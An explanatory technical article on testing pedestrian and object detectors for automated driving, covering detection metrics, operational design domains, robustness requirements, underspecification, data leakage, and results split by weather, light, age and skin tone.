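# Stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluation of perception models for automated driving

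## Perception models, operating conditions and robustness requirements

A perception model is trained to turn a vehicle's sensor data into a description of the road scene, such as where the other cars are, where the lane runs and whether someone is stepping off the kerb. An automated driving system uses that description to plan its steering and braking. A model that works well on a clear afternoon may miss pedestrians in fog, at night or through a dirty lens, so its developers have to show how well it performs in such conditions. The usual measure is an average score over a large set of labelled recordings. Engineers use three further test designs, stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluation, to find failures that an average can hide.

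### What a perception model produces and how engineers score it

Automated vehicles typically carry at least cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points). Perception software combines these data into a world model, in most systems a list of the road users around the vehicle, and passes it to the planning software. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts errors in such a list by what is wrong with the entry. A road user may be missing, a pedestrian may appear as a cyclist, or a car's listed speed may be too low.

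The two most important perception tasks here are object detection and semantic segmentation. In object detection, the model draws a box around each object, in the image or in three-dimensional space, and gives the box a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point, so an image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels requires two million classifications. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht et al., 2024) points out that the number of possible functions from so many inputs to so many outputs is too large to analyse exhaustively. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves mostly by running it on test data and counting its errors.

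To count a detector's errors, engineers need reference boxes that mark where the objects really are, and a rule for when a predicted box matches one. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. For example, suppose the reference box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, which is a match at a common threshold of 0.5. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33 and the detector has made two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false box.

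Matched boxes are true positives (TP), missed objects are false negatives (FN), and boxes without a matching object are false positives (FP). Two ratios follow:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. Suppose a test set contains 200 pedestrians and the detector outputs 190 pedestrian boxes, of which 180 match real pedestrians. Recall is then 180/200, or 0.90, and precision is 180/190, or about 0.95.

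A developer can trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by moving the confidence threshold below which the system discards a box. A lower threshold keeps more real pedestrians but usually more false detections too. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes (some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds). mAP is useful for ranking detectors, but it is a poor measure of pedestrian detection in particular. A detector with an average precision of 0.9 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians has the same mean as one with 0.7 for both. mAP also covers a range of confidence thresholds, while a vehicle will normally run at only one.

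For segmentation, engineers compute IoU over pixels. For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the model and the reference assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mean IoU is the average of these values over the classes.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, compares a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision in the clips it lets through, because one harmful clip is worse than several lost harmless ones. A shop may prioritize recall and accept false alerts if the system catches most thieves. Pedestrian detection resembles shoplifter detection, but with far higher stakes. False detections are dangerous too, because a car that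 brakes hard for nobody may be hit from behind. UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products. In the voting version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer who claims acceptable perception performance in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) must report at least the false negative and false positive rates. These rates do not measure errors in the estimated walking speed of pedestrians whom the model detects.

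### The operational design domain

A recall of 0.90 means little unless one knows on which roads and in what weather the recordings were made. SAE International, the engineering society behind the standard J3016, uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. The definition, as quoted by Abrecht and colleagues, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Mountain roads, for instance, are outside the ODD of a vehicle developed for highways.

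Safety engineers describe operating conditions in words, such as "motorway, daylight, light rain" or "fog with visibility above 100 metres", whereas a perception model receives pixel values and point clouds. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish two distributions. The ODD distribution covers properties of the world, such as weather, road features and kinds of traffic participant, and how often each occurs. The sensor data distribution covers the inputs that a given sensor delivers, together with their correct labels, and depends on the state of the world. The same ODD distribution thus produces a different data distribution for each sensor. For example, fog lowers the contrast of a camera image, while in a lidar scan it can add stray points where droplets have reflected the laser.

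Either distribution can change, and the two do not always change together. If a supplier fits a new camera, or the old one ages, the pixels change while the roads and the weather stay the same. When electric scooters arrived in cities, both the world and the sensor data changed. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no scooter riders and that a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians. A test team that checks only the human description can miss a change that affects only the pixels, because recordings with the right share of scenes tagged "fog" may still come from a camera that the production vehicle does not carry.

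A more detailed description of the operational design domain (ODD) would still be incomplete. Developers can list the signs, lanes and road users at an intersection, then add illumination, colours and textures, but the combinations become practically infinite well before the list reaches individual pixels. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD description is always coarse and should guide data collection, which must then capture the unspecified detail by chance through varied real-world recordings. Developers still have only a sample, so any score they compute is an estimate of performance in the ODD, and it may be systematically off if the sample leaves out, for example, foggy nights.

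### The cause-and-effect chain of ISO 21448

A pedestrian detector can fail in fog even when every component of the car works as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses such hazards. It covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the vehicle's specification or shortfalls in the performance of its electronic elements.

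Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's model of how such a weakness leads to danger. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the system. The element then produces a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency and which may contribute to hazardous vehicle behaviour. In one of their examples, an adversarial patch, a pattern that disrupts image recognition, is stuck near a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition, and the network's brittleness is the source of the weakness. The detector misses the sign, and the car may drive through the intersection.

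In another example, the triggering condition is a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was absent from the network's training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means "stop", the output is wrong but the car still stops, so no hazard arises. How often perception errors lead to accidents therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle.

For example, a detector that has learned to rely on the sharp outline of legs against the road might miss a pedestrian when fog blurs that outline. The pedestrian would then be missing from the object list, and the planning software would not brake unless radar detected the person. Developers can choose the fog and observe the list, but they can rarely inspect the detector's reliance on outlines, and they cannot assume that a retrained model will share it. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally on ordinary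 test data but behave differently elsewhere, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Regulators are mainly concerned with how the whole vehicle performs. According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this in simulation, on test tracks and in real-world trials. A perception team therefore needs a robustness requirement that translates this demand on the whole vehicle into one on its own component, stated in terms of triggering conditions and outputs.

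### What makes a robustness requirement testable

The requirement "The detector shall be robust to fog" is ambiguous because it specifies neither the density of the fog nor the metric. Two engineers could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same detector if one measured recall in thin mist and the other counted false detections in fog so dense that a human driver would stop.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, supply the missing parts. On their account robustness is a relation with four terms. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, such as recall. The *modifier* is the thing that changes, here the fog. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is the largest change in the target that one will accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier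 M, in domain D and with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The function d measures how far the target has moved. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than waiting for it to take that value. The distinction matters for fog because foggy recordings may also differ from clear ones in road and time of day.

The words "for every" make this definition demanding. All values in the domain count equally, however rare, so a detector that performs well in most fog but fails at one density within the domain is not robust over that domain. The domain therefore needs a limit. Tamponi and colleagues report that the European technical report on the robustness of neural networks refers to maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No model could meet that requirement because, as Freiesleben and Grote argue from the no-free-lunch theorems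 of learning theory, there are always some data on which performance drops.

The definition is not enough for safety because it measures change from a starting state and sets no minimum level of performance. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear weather and 58% in fog is robust by this definition but misses too many pedestrians to be useful. Freiesleben and Grote accept the point and treat good performance under training conditions as a precondition of any robustness analysis. Others include the level of performance in the concept itself. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), which uses pedestrian detection as an example, treats robustness as recall in the presence of perturbations. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) want every robustness claim to name the system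 or model under assessment, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. Their example is a classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated severity.

A requirement for pedestrian detection can contain both. The following wording will serve as the running example, and all its figures are invented:

*In fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres, the pedestrian detector shall have a recall of at least 0.90, and its recall shall be no more than 5 percentage points below its recall in clear weather.*

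| Part | "Robust to fog" | Running requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | missing | recall for pedestrians |
| Modifier | fog | fog |
| Domain | missing | visibility of 100 to 200 metres |
| Tolerance | missing | a fall of at most 5 points |
| Floor | missing | recall of at least 0.90 |

A detector can satisfy one clause and fail the other. One with a recall of 0.93 in clear weather and 0.89 in fog satisfies the limit on the fall but misses the floor. One that goes from 0.97 to 0.91 clears the floor but fails the limit. A third that goes from 0.94 to 0.90 passes both clauses, although its recall is lower than the second detector's in both conditions. The best reason for limiting the fall is probably that a steep fall suggests fog disturbs the detector, and recall may drop much further in somewhat thicker fog or in fog at dusk. If the team isn't worried about this, the floor alone is enough.

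Even this wording leaves some settings open. The test plan has to fix the IoU threshold and the distance up to which pedestrians count. It also has to hold the confidence threshold constant across both kinds of weather or cap the number of false positives, since a developer could otherwise raise recall in fog by accepting many false detections. The test also requires knowing where the pedestrians actually were. If neither the model nor the people labelling the foggy images can see a pedestrian, the miss is not counted and the measured recall is too high. A pass would also apply only to fog because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

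D'Amour and colleagues describe three test designs that can provide evidence of whether a model meets a requirement like this one. Stratified evaluation divides a test set into slices that each share a stated property, such as fog, and compares the model's performance across them. Shifted evaluation measures average performance on data whose distribution differs in a chosen way from the training distribution. Contrastive evaluation compares the model's outputs on matched inputs that differ only by a known change, such as the same street scene with and without fog.

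## Whether a high average score is enough

Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests all take extra work, since someone has to tag recordings by condition, collect unfamiliar data or build matched scenes. A team with one large, representative test set could skip all three. Such a set would already contain fog, darkness and dirty lenses in the proportions the vehicle encounters, and the average score would include every error they cause.

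### The case for one representative test set

Suppose a developer picks n pedestrians at random from all those the vehicle will meet in use, labels them, and counts the share that the detector misses. If the picks are independent and the true miss rate is p, the measured share is an unbiased estimate of p, which means that over many such samples it would be neither too high nor too low on average. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

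SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model misses 5% of 10,000 pedestrians, the standard error of its miss rate is about 0.22 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.43 points to either side. Testing on four times as many pedestrians would halve both.

Random sampling works even when nobody knows what makes pedestrians hard to detect. If low sun on wet asphalt dazzles the camera, such scenes appear in a random sample about as often as they do on the road, even if no engineer has thought of them. This is an advantage because no description of the ODD can list everything that matters.

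The other designs do not give a field error rate without further assumptions. Recall on a fog slice can contribute to such a rate only if we know what share of the pedestrians the vehicle encounters are in fog. A score on shifted data holds for the shifted distribution, and the number of outputs that change between matched scenes is not an error rate in traffic. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) are mostly critical of averages in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, but they concede that ordinary testing would give good guarantees about an application if developers could establish what data it will encounter.

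Some evidence also suggests that models with better ordinary scores perform better in bad conditions. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested segmentation models on almost 400,000 corrupted images, including some street scenes, and found that robustness rose with ordinary performance in most cases. The exceptions can be large, however. *RESBev* (2026) compares four models that draw a bird's-eye view of the road from camera images. On clean data, SimpleBEV had the highest IoU at 55.7%, compared with 46.7% for BEVFormer. In simulated snow, SimpleBEV fell to 17.4% and BEVFormer to 28.1%. The other two models scored lower than SimpleBEV in both conditions, so the clean scores ranked those three models correctly but did not identify the best model in snow.

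### What the average can hide

Suppose 98% of the pedestrians in a test set appear in clear weather, where the detector has a recall of 0.95, and 2% appear in fog. If recall in fog is 0.92, the average is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.949.

If recall in fog is only 0.50, the average is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.941.

The first detector meets both clauses of the running requirement. The second misses half the pedestrians in fog, yet its average recall is less than one percentage point lower. A larger test set would not help, because a detector with a recall of 0.941 in both kinds of weather would meet the requirement with the same average as the second. To tell those two apart, the team has to measure recall in fog separately.

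Adding a realistic share of snow to the test set would not have changed the choice between SimpleBEV and BEVFormer either. In a simple average of their clean and snow scores, weighted by share of the data, SimpleBEV stays ahead until snow makes up about 46% of the data.

The average is still correct. The detector with a recall of 0.50 in fog misses only slightly more pedestrians overall than the one with 0.92. But a requirement about fog concerns only 2% of the data, which barely affects the average.

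### Repeated scenes and leakage

Observations in driving data are rarely independent. In 20 seconds at a red light, a camera recording ten frames a second takes 200 nearly identical pictures of the same waiting pedestrian, and a detector that finds her in one frame will probably find her in most of the others. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If 10,000 labelled pedestrians come in clips of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 (both figures are invented), they are equivalent to about 950 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.71 points. The 0.8-point gap between the two detectors above would then be hard to distinguish from noise.

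Many researchers report scores without error bars. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled papers from the 2019 to 2021 editions of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found 73 that evaluated a model. Of these, 72 used test data drawn in the same way as the training data, six gave error bars and none reported statistical significance.

Similar frames within a test set make the score look too precise. If similar frames end up in both the training and the test data, the score becomes too high, which is called data leakage. One practitioner quoted in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, which can put neighbouring frames from one drive in both sets. Another account in the same study describes unexpectedly high performance in scenarios where the team had little data and expected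 poor results. An inflated score is especially harmful there, because a team may stop collecting data for the scenarios that need it.

Putting each drive entirely in the training set or the test set is not always enough, because vehicles return to the same streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They retrained three such models on a split that keeps training and test locations apart, and compared the original and retrained versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The retrained versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on the benchmark's driving score, while a baseline without sensors lost 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points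 at places that an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere.

The cause seems to be that DiffusionDrive had memorised the streets. With the original split, the road surface in its maps had an IoU of 0.659 in the areas its sensors could see and 0.654 in the areas they could not, which is hard to explain otherwise. Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives instead of single scenes so that their confidence intervals would not be too narrow.

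Geographic overlap between training and test data probably inflates the scores of pedestrian detectors less than those of models that predict maps or paths. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that over 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lie within 5 metres of a training sample, and that some mapping models lose more than 45 points of mAP when tested on separate locations. The paper accepts a split by time as fair for object detection, because it keeps the same vehicle in the same position from appearing in both training and test data. Pedestrians will also have moved by the next drive, although a detector might still benefit from having seen the lamp posts and shop windows behind them.

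Whether overlap between training and test locations is an error depends on where the vehicle will drive. If a taxi service trains its model on the streets it will serve, a test set from those streets correctly represents its operating conditions. A car sold across a continent will also drive in cities absent from the training data, so a split that assigns each city to a single set, as Abrecht and colleagues report for the Cityscapes dataset, is more representative.

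### Underspecification

Even a representative test set without leakage measures only one trained model on one distribution. This measurement may reveal little about the model's behaviour on other data, because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe. If a model that recognises pedestrians by their bodies and one that relies partly on the pavement behind them have the same error on the training distribution, a training procedure that responds only to that error does not favour either. The result may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the initial weights.

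In their 2020 vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues studied image classification, in which a model gives one label to a whole picture. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pre-trained starting point, varying the seed and how the new weights were initialised. They tested all the copies on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, the same images with synthetic corruptions at the highest severity, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

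| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies performed almost identically on ordinary images, but on pixelated images a copy one standard deviation above the mean reached about 22% accuracy and a copy one standard deviation below it about 17%. Chance does not explain this spread, because independent errors on the 50,000 validation images would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 points at this accuracy. The size of the effect depends heavily on the corruption and is small for brightness. BiT, which was trained on far more data, varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images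 but more on images with changed contrast.

The ordinary score was little help in identifying the better copies. It correlated only weakly with the corruption scores, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This does not prove that the scores are unrelated, because the intervals are wide with only 50 and 30 models, and a correlation is hard to detect when the ordinary scores barely differ. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). Two ResNet-50 copies classified 51% of the ObjectNet images differently, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same classes.

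D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests, and they used all three designs. The corruption and ObjectNet tests are shifted evaluations. For a stratified evaluation, they trained ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and compared accuracy by skin type. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for most of this. For a contrastive evaluation, they gave language models sets of sentences that differed only in their subject, such as "a man", "a woman" or a profession. The models' ordinary scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between their gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

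Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, provides the best evidence that a high average score can be enough. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the test set into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their higher scores were mostly luck. A team that cares only about data from the training distribution can therefore train once and trust the score. But when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, Jordan found large, real differences between runs.

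### Evidence closer to driving

No one appears to have repeated the full vision experiment with a driving detector, which would mean training dozens of copies and scoring each in fog, snow and darkness. Newer studies cover parts of it. In *EviScope*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a camera and radar detector for trucks seven times with different seeds. The mean mAP on ordinary validation data was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Detectors may therefore vary noticeably from run to run even on ordinary data, but these seven scores do not show whether the variation grows in bad weather.

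A closer parallel comes from outside driving. *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports three training runs of a model that labels the parts of bridges in 3D scans. The mean IoU was 62.6% on data like the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 52.2% on the shifted data, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Underspecification predicts this wider spread on shifted data. However, one weak run accounts for most of the spread, and that run also had the lowest score on data like the training data.

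*Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025), by contrast, reports similar results across seeds. Its detector, adapted from clear street scenes to the same kind of scenes with synthetic fog, reached an mAP of 46.9, 46.7 and 47.4% with three seeds. But the adaptation used unlabelled foggy images, so fog was no longer an unfamiliar condition. The small spread is compatible with underspecification if data from a condition determine how a model behaves in it. It also suggests that seeds matter most in conditions missing from the training data.

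Training on more varied data does not necessarily lower a model's score on the ordinary test. In *ACDC* (2021), a segmentation model trained jointly on Cityscapes and on images from adverse conditions reached a mean IoU of 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on the adverse images. It scored higher on Cityscapes than a model trained on Cityscapes alone, which did poorly on the adverse images. A team that looked only at the Cityscapes scores could not have known how much the two models differed in adverse conditions.

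If the test set represents the field, underspecification is harmless for the overall error rate, because pixelated images that occur in use also occur in the test set. But a retrained detector can still fail a requirement about a rare condition without a visible change in the average, for the same reason as in the fog example. If recall in fog varied between retrained detectors with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and fog made up 2% of the data, it would add only about 0.05 points to the variation of the average. A team that retrains its detector every month could therefore see a steady average while recall in fog moved up and down by several points. The team has to repeat the fog test for each new version, because one model's pass does not carry over to the next.

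### Rare and severe failures

Testing in fog leaves a more basic problem with averages. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that an average over shifted data still gives every image and every error the same weight, so it reveals little about rare, severe failures. A model with 99% accuracy may have its worst weaknesses in the remaining 1%. Missing a can on the road and missing a pedestrian both count as one error. A missed stop sign also counts the same whether or not cyclists or pedestrians are in the picture, although it is far more dangerous when they are.

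Hutchinson and colleagues trace the problem to assumptions that evaluators seldom state. One is that the input no longer matters once the model has produced its output, so missing a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as missing one who is crossing the road. Another is that all failures are equally bad. Metrics that weight dangerous errors more heavily drop the second assumption, but they still need enough dangerous cases, and a random sample contains very few. If a tester sees no failures in n independent encounters, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one encounter in a million therefore takes about three million labelled encounters without a failure.

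Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that testers design cases for specific dangers and rank them by severity, as software engineers do. Such tests find failures much faster than random sampling, but they do not show how often the failures will happen. Suppose a detector misses a child who steps out from behind a parked van in 3 of 20 staged scenes. A fleet could meet this failure weekly or once in ten years, depending on how often children step out from behind vans in front of it. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as the product of exposure and severity, and staged scenes give no estimate of exposure.

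The team can estimate how often children appear near parked vans by counting such cases in ordinary driving records, without waiting for the detector to fail. Multiplying that frequency by the miss rate in the staged scenes gives a rough failure rate for the road, provided that the staged children are about as hard to detect as real ones.

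## Stratified evaluation: results split by weather, light, distance and object type

A team that wants to know how its detector performs in fog can start by scoring the foggy scenes in its existing test set separately from the rest, if there are any. This requires a label for the condition of each scene or object, but no new recordings or simulated weather.

### From an attribute to a slice score

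In the definition that D'Amour and colleagues give, the tester chooses an attribute A, such as weather, and divides the test set D′ into the slices

D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a},

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer and a one value of the attribute, such as fog. The tester computes the same metric on each slice and compares the results. For a detector the units are usually single objects rather than images, because one image may show a pedestrian at 10 metres and another at 80.

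Recall is easy to split by attributes of the pedestrian because every real pedestrian has a distance, a size and a degree of occlusion, which place each miss in a definite slice. A false detection doesn't correspond to a real person, so it has no age or clothing. Testers can therefore split precision by weather or time of day, but not by attributes of the person.

The obvious attributes to split results by are weather, light, road type and distance, which come from the description of the ODD. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* that testers also need attributes of the object and its immediate surroundings. A model may find people in front of buildings but not in front of a park, recognise them from the front but not from the side, or fail to pick one person out of a crowd. A score for the class "person" averages over these cases, so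 it doesn't show which ones the model fails on.

Human annotators can then record the attributes, but this is expensive for large datasets. A simulator can record them automatically, since the software that draws the scene already has the position and type of every object. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a modified version of the driving simulator CARLA that exports such data with every image. For real recordings, a second model can assign the labels, but evaluators then have to correct for its errors.

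### Requirements tied to an operating context

The best argument for stratified evaluation is that engineers can write safety requirements in the same form as the results. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating each requirement as a level of performance plus a partial operational domain (POD), a bounded part of the ODD in which the performance must hold. In the paper's example, when a vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all conditions of a named POD. A slice containing only recordings from that POD tests only that requirement. If the detector fails, the team knows which conditions its training data should cover better.

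To list the PODs, they use situation coverage, which Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) introduced in *Situation coverage* for testing autonomous robots. It measures the share of relevant outside situations that the tests have included, whereas ordinary software coverage measures the share of the program code that the tests have run.

The 2025 method applies this to degraded cameras. Engineers start from a published list of thirty noise factors and keep those that alter the brightness or position of pixels. They give each remaining factor two or three states, such as no scratch, a light scratch and a heavy scratch on the lens, and note which factors occur together. Then they list all feasible combinations within each of five groups of factors, which gives 72 combinations for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for wear and misuse, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with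 the rest of the vehicle.

That makes 252 situations, each with its own requirement, which a large test programme could handle. Combining the five groups would give more than 80 million. The method avoids this by keeping the groups separate, but then no grid includes a scratched lens in low light, because scratches and illumination belong to different groups. The method is still a proposal. Shahbeigi and colleagues used expert judgements only as illustrations and tested no model.

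*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, sets numerical requirements for a model that detects lane markings, used by a car keeping to its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. The car's probability of leaving the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this limit, the paper derives a requirement for perception that the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The model itself must then have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

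These requirements first apply in one POD, such as sunshine. The engineers then add other PODs, such as rain, until together the PODs cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model.

The figures follow less strictly from the vehicle's safety target than their three decimal places suggest. One calculation in the case study gave a required accuracy of 0.973, but the engineers settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and validation results. The choice of attributes also depends on judgement. The case study lists ambient temperature as something lane detection may not depend on, while the paper on camera noise includes extreme temperature among its factors.

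A full grid shows which situations a team has tested, but filling it may be no better than random testing for finding faults. Proma and Alexander (2023) planted faults in a simulated car at a road intersection and found that their version of situation coverage, which generates tests from a situation grid, had no advantage over randomly generated tests.

### The fog requirement on two slices

The running requirement asks for a recall of at least 0.90 in fog and a fall of at most 5 points from clear weather. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians in clear scenes and 1,000 in different, foggy scenes, and the detector finds 950 of the first and 920 of the second. (These figures are invented, and the intervals below treat the pedestrians as independent.)

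Recall in fog is 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 0.94. The lower end is just above 0.90 before rounding, so the detector meets the floor. The fall is 3 points, and its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

which gives an interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points. The test therefore does not establish the 5-point limit, although the measured fall is well inside it. With the same recalls, about 1,200 pedestrians in each condition would bring the upper end just below 5. Pairs of matched scenes would usually need fewer.

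The verdict also depends on which limit the team uses. A team that only wants to rule out too large a fall could use a one-sided 95% limit, which is 4.8 points here, and the detector would pass. The team has to choose the limit before it sees the data.

Now suppose that 800 of the foggy pedestrians appear by day, where the detector finds 768, and 200 at night, where it finds 152. Recall is 0.96 by day and 0.76 at night. The night interval runs from 0.70 to 0.82, so the night slice clearly fails a floor of 0.90. The fog slice as a whole still passes because its score averages the day and night results.

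The pass also depends on how the team happened to collect its foggy scenes. If wₐ is the share of pedestrians whom the vehicle will meet in condition a, and Rₐ is the recall there, the recall to expect in the field is

R = Σ wₐ Rₐ.

When 20% of the pedestrians in fog are recorded at night, as in the test set, R is 0.92. If the real share is 40%, R drops to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.88, with an interval from 0.855 to 0.905, and the detector no longer meets the floor. Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the small night slice, so more night recordings would narrow the interval most.

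### Fog or darkness

A slice labelled "fog" can differ from the clear slice in many other ways. Suppose the clear scenes include fewer night recordings than the foggy ones:

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 873 of 900 (0.97) | 768 of 800 (0.96) |
| Night | 77 of 100 (0.77) | 152 of 200 (0.76) |
| All | 950 of 1,000 (0.95) | 920 of 1,000 (0.92) |

At a given time of day, recall is only 1 point lower in fog. The other 2 points of the drop come from the foggy scenes having twice as many pedestrians at night. The detector's main problem is darkness, so collecting foggy daytime images in response to the overall result would barely improve recall.

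Splitting by both attributes reveals the cause here because the labels include time of day, but results cannot be split by an attribute that nobody recorded. The Lamarr Institute article describes a test in which a single simulated pedestrian moved around a street scene. As expected, the model detected the pedestrian better when it was nearer, but it performed differently on the two sides of the scene, so something other than distance also mattered. According to the article, low performance in one slice may come from location, contrast and occlusion acting together.

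Confounding of this kind matters most when a team wants to know why a detector fails. A requirement that the detector find 90% of pedestrians in foggy traffic applies no matter what causes the misses. Confounding affects the 5-point limit more, because that limit is meant to show whether fog disturbs the detector.

### Pedestrian detection by age and skin tone

The same difficulty arises in real data. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight trained pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. One dataset already had labels for light and dark skin. The study covered only pedestrians at least 50 pixels high with little or no occlusion. They computed the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, for each group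 and compared groups with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error.

On average, the eight detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and missed pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones, so much of the gap probably reflects size. The gap puts children at greater risk whatever its cause, but if the cause is size, better detection of small objects should help more than training on more pictures of children close to the camera.

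The result for skin tone varied more between detectors. On average, the detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned and 31.1% of light-skinned pedestrians, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly all of it, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points. Among the other six detectors, the gap ranged from 3.4 points against dark-skinned pedestrians to 2.7 points in their favour.

A revised version of the paper, titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports much smaller skin-tone gaps. It divides the images into three levels of contrast, and the average gap is at most 0.8 points at each level. YOLOX, which missed 38.8% of dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version, now misses fewer than 5% at every level. The gap between children and adults remains about 20 points.

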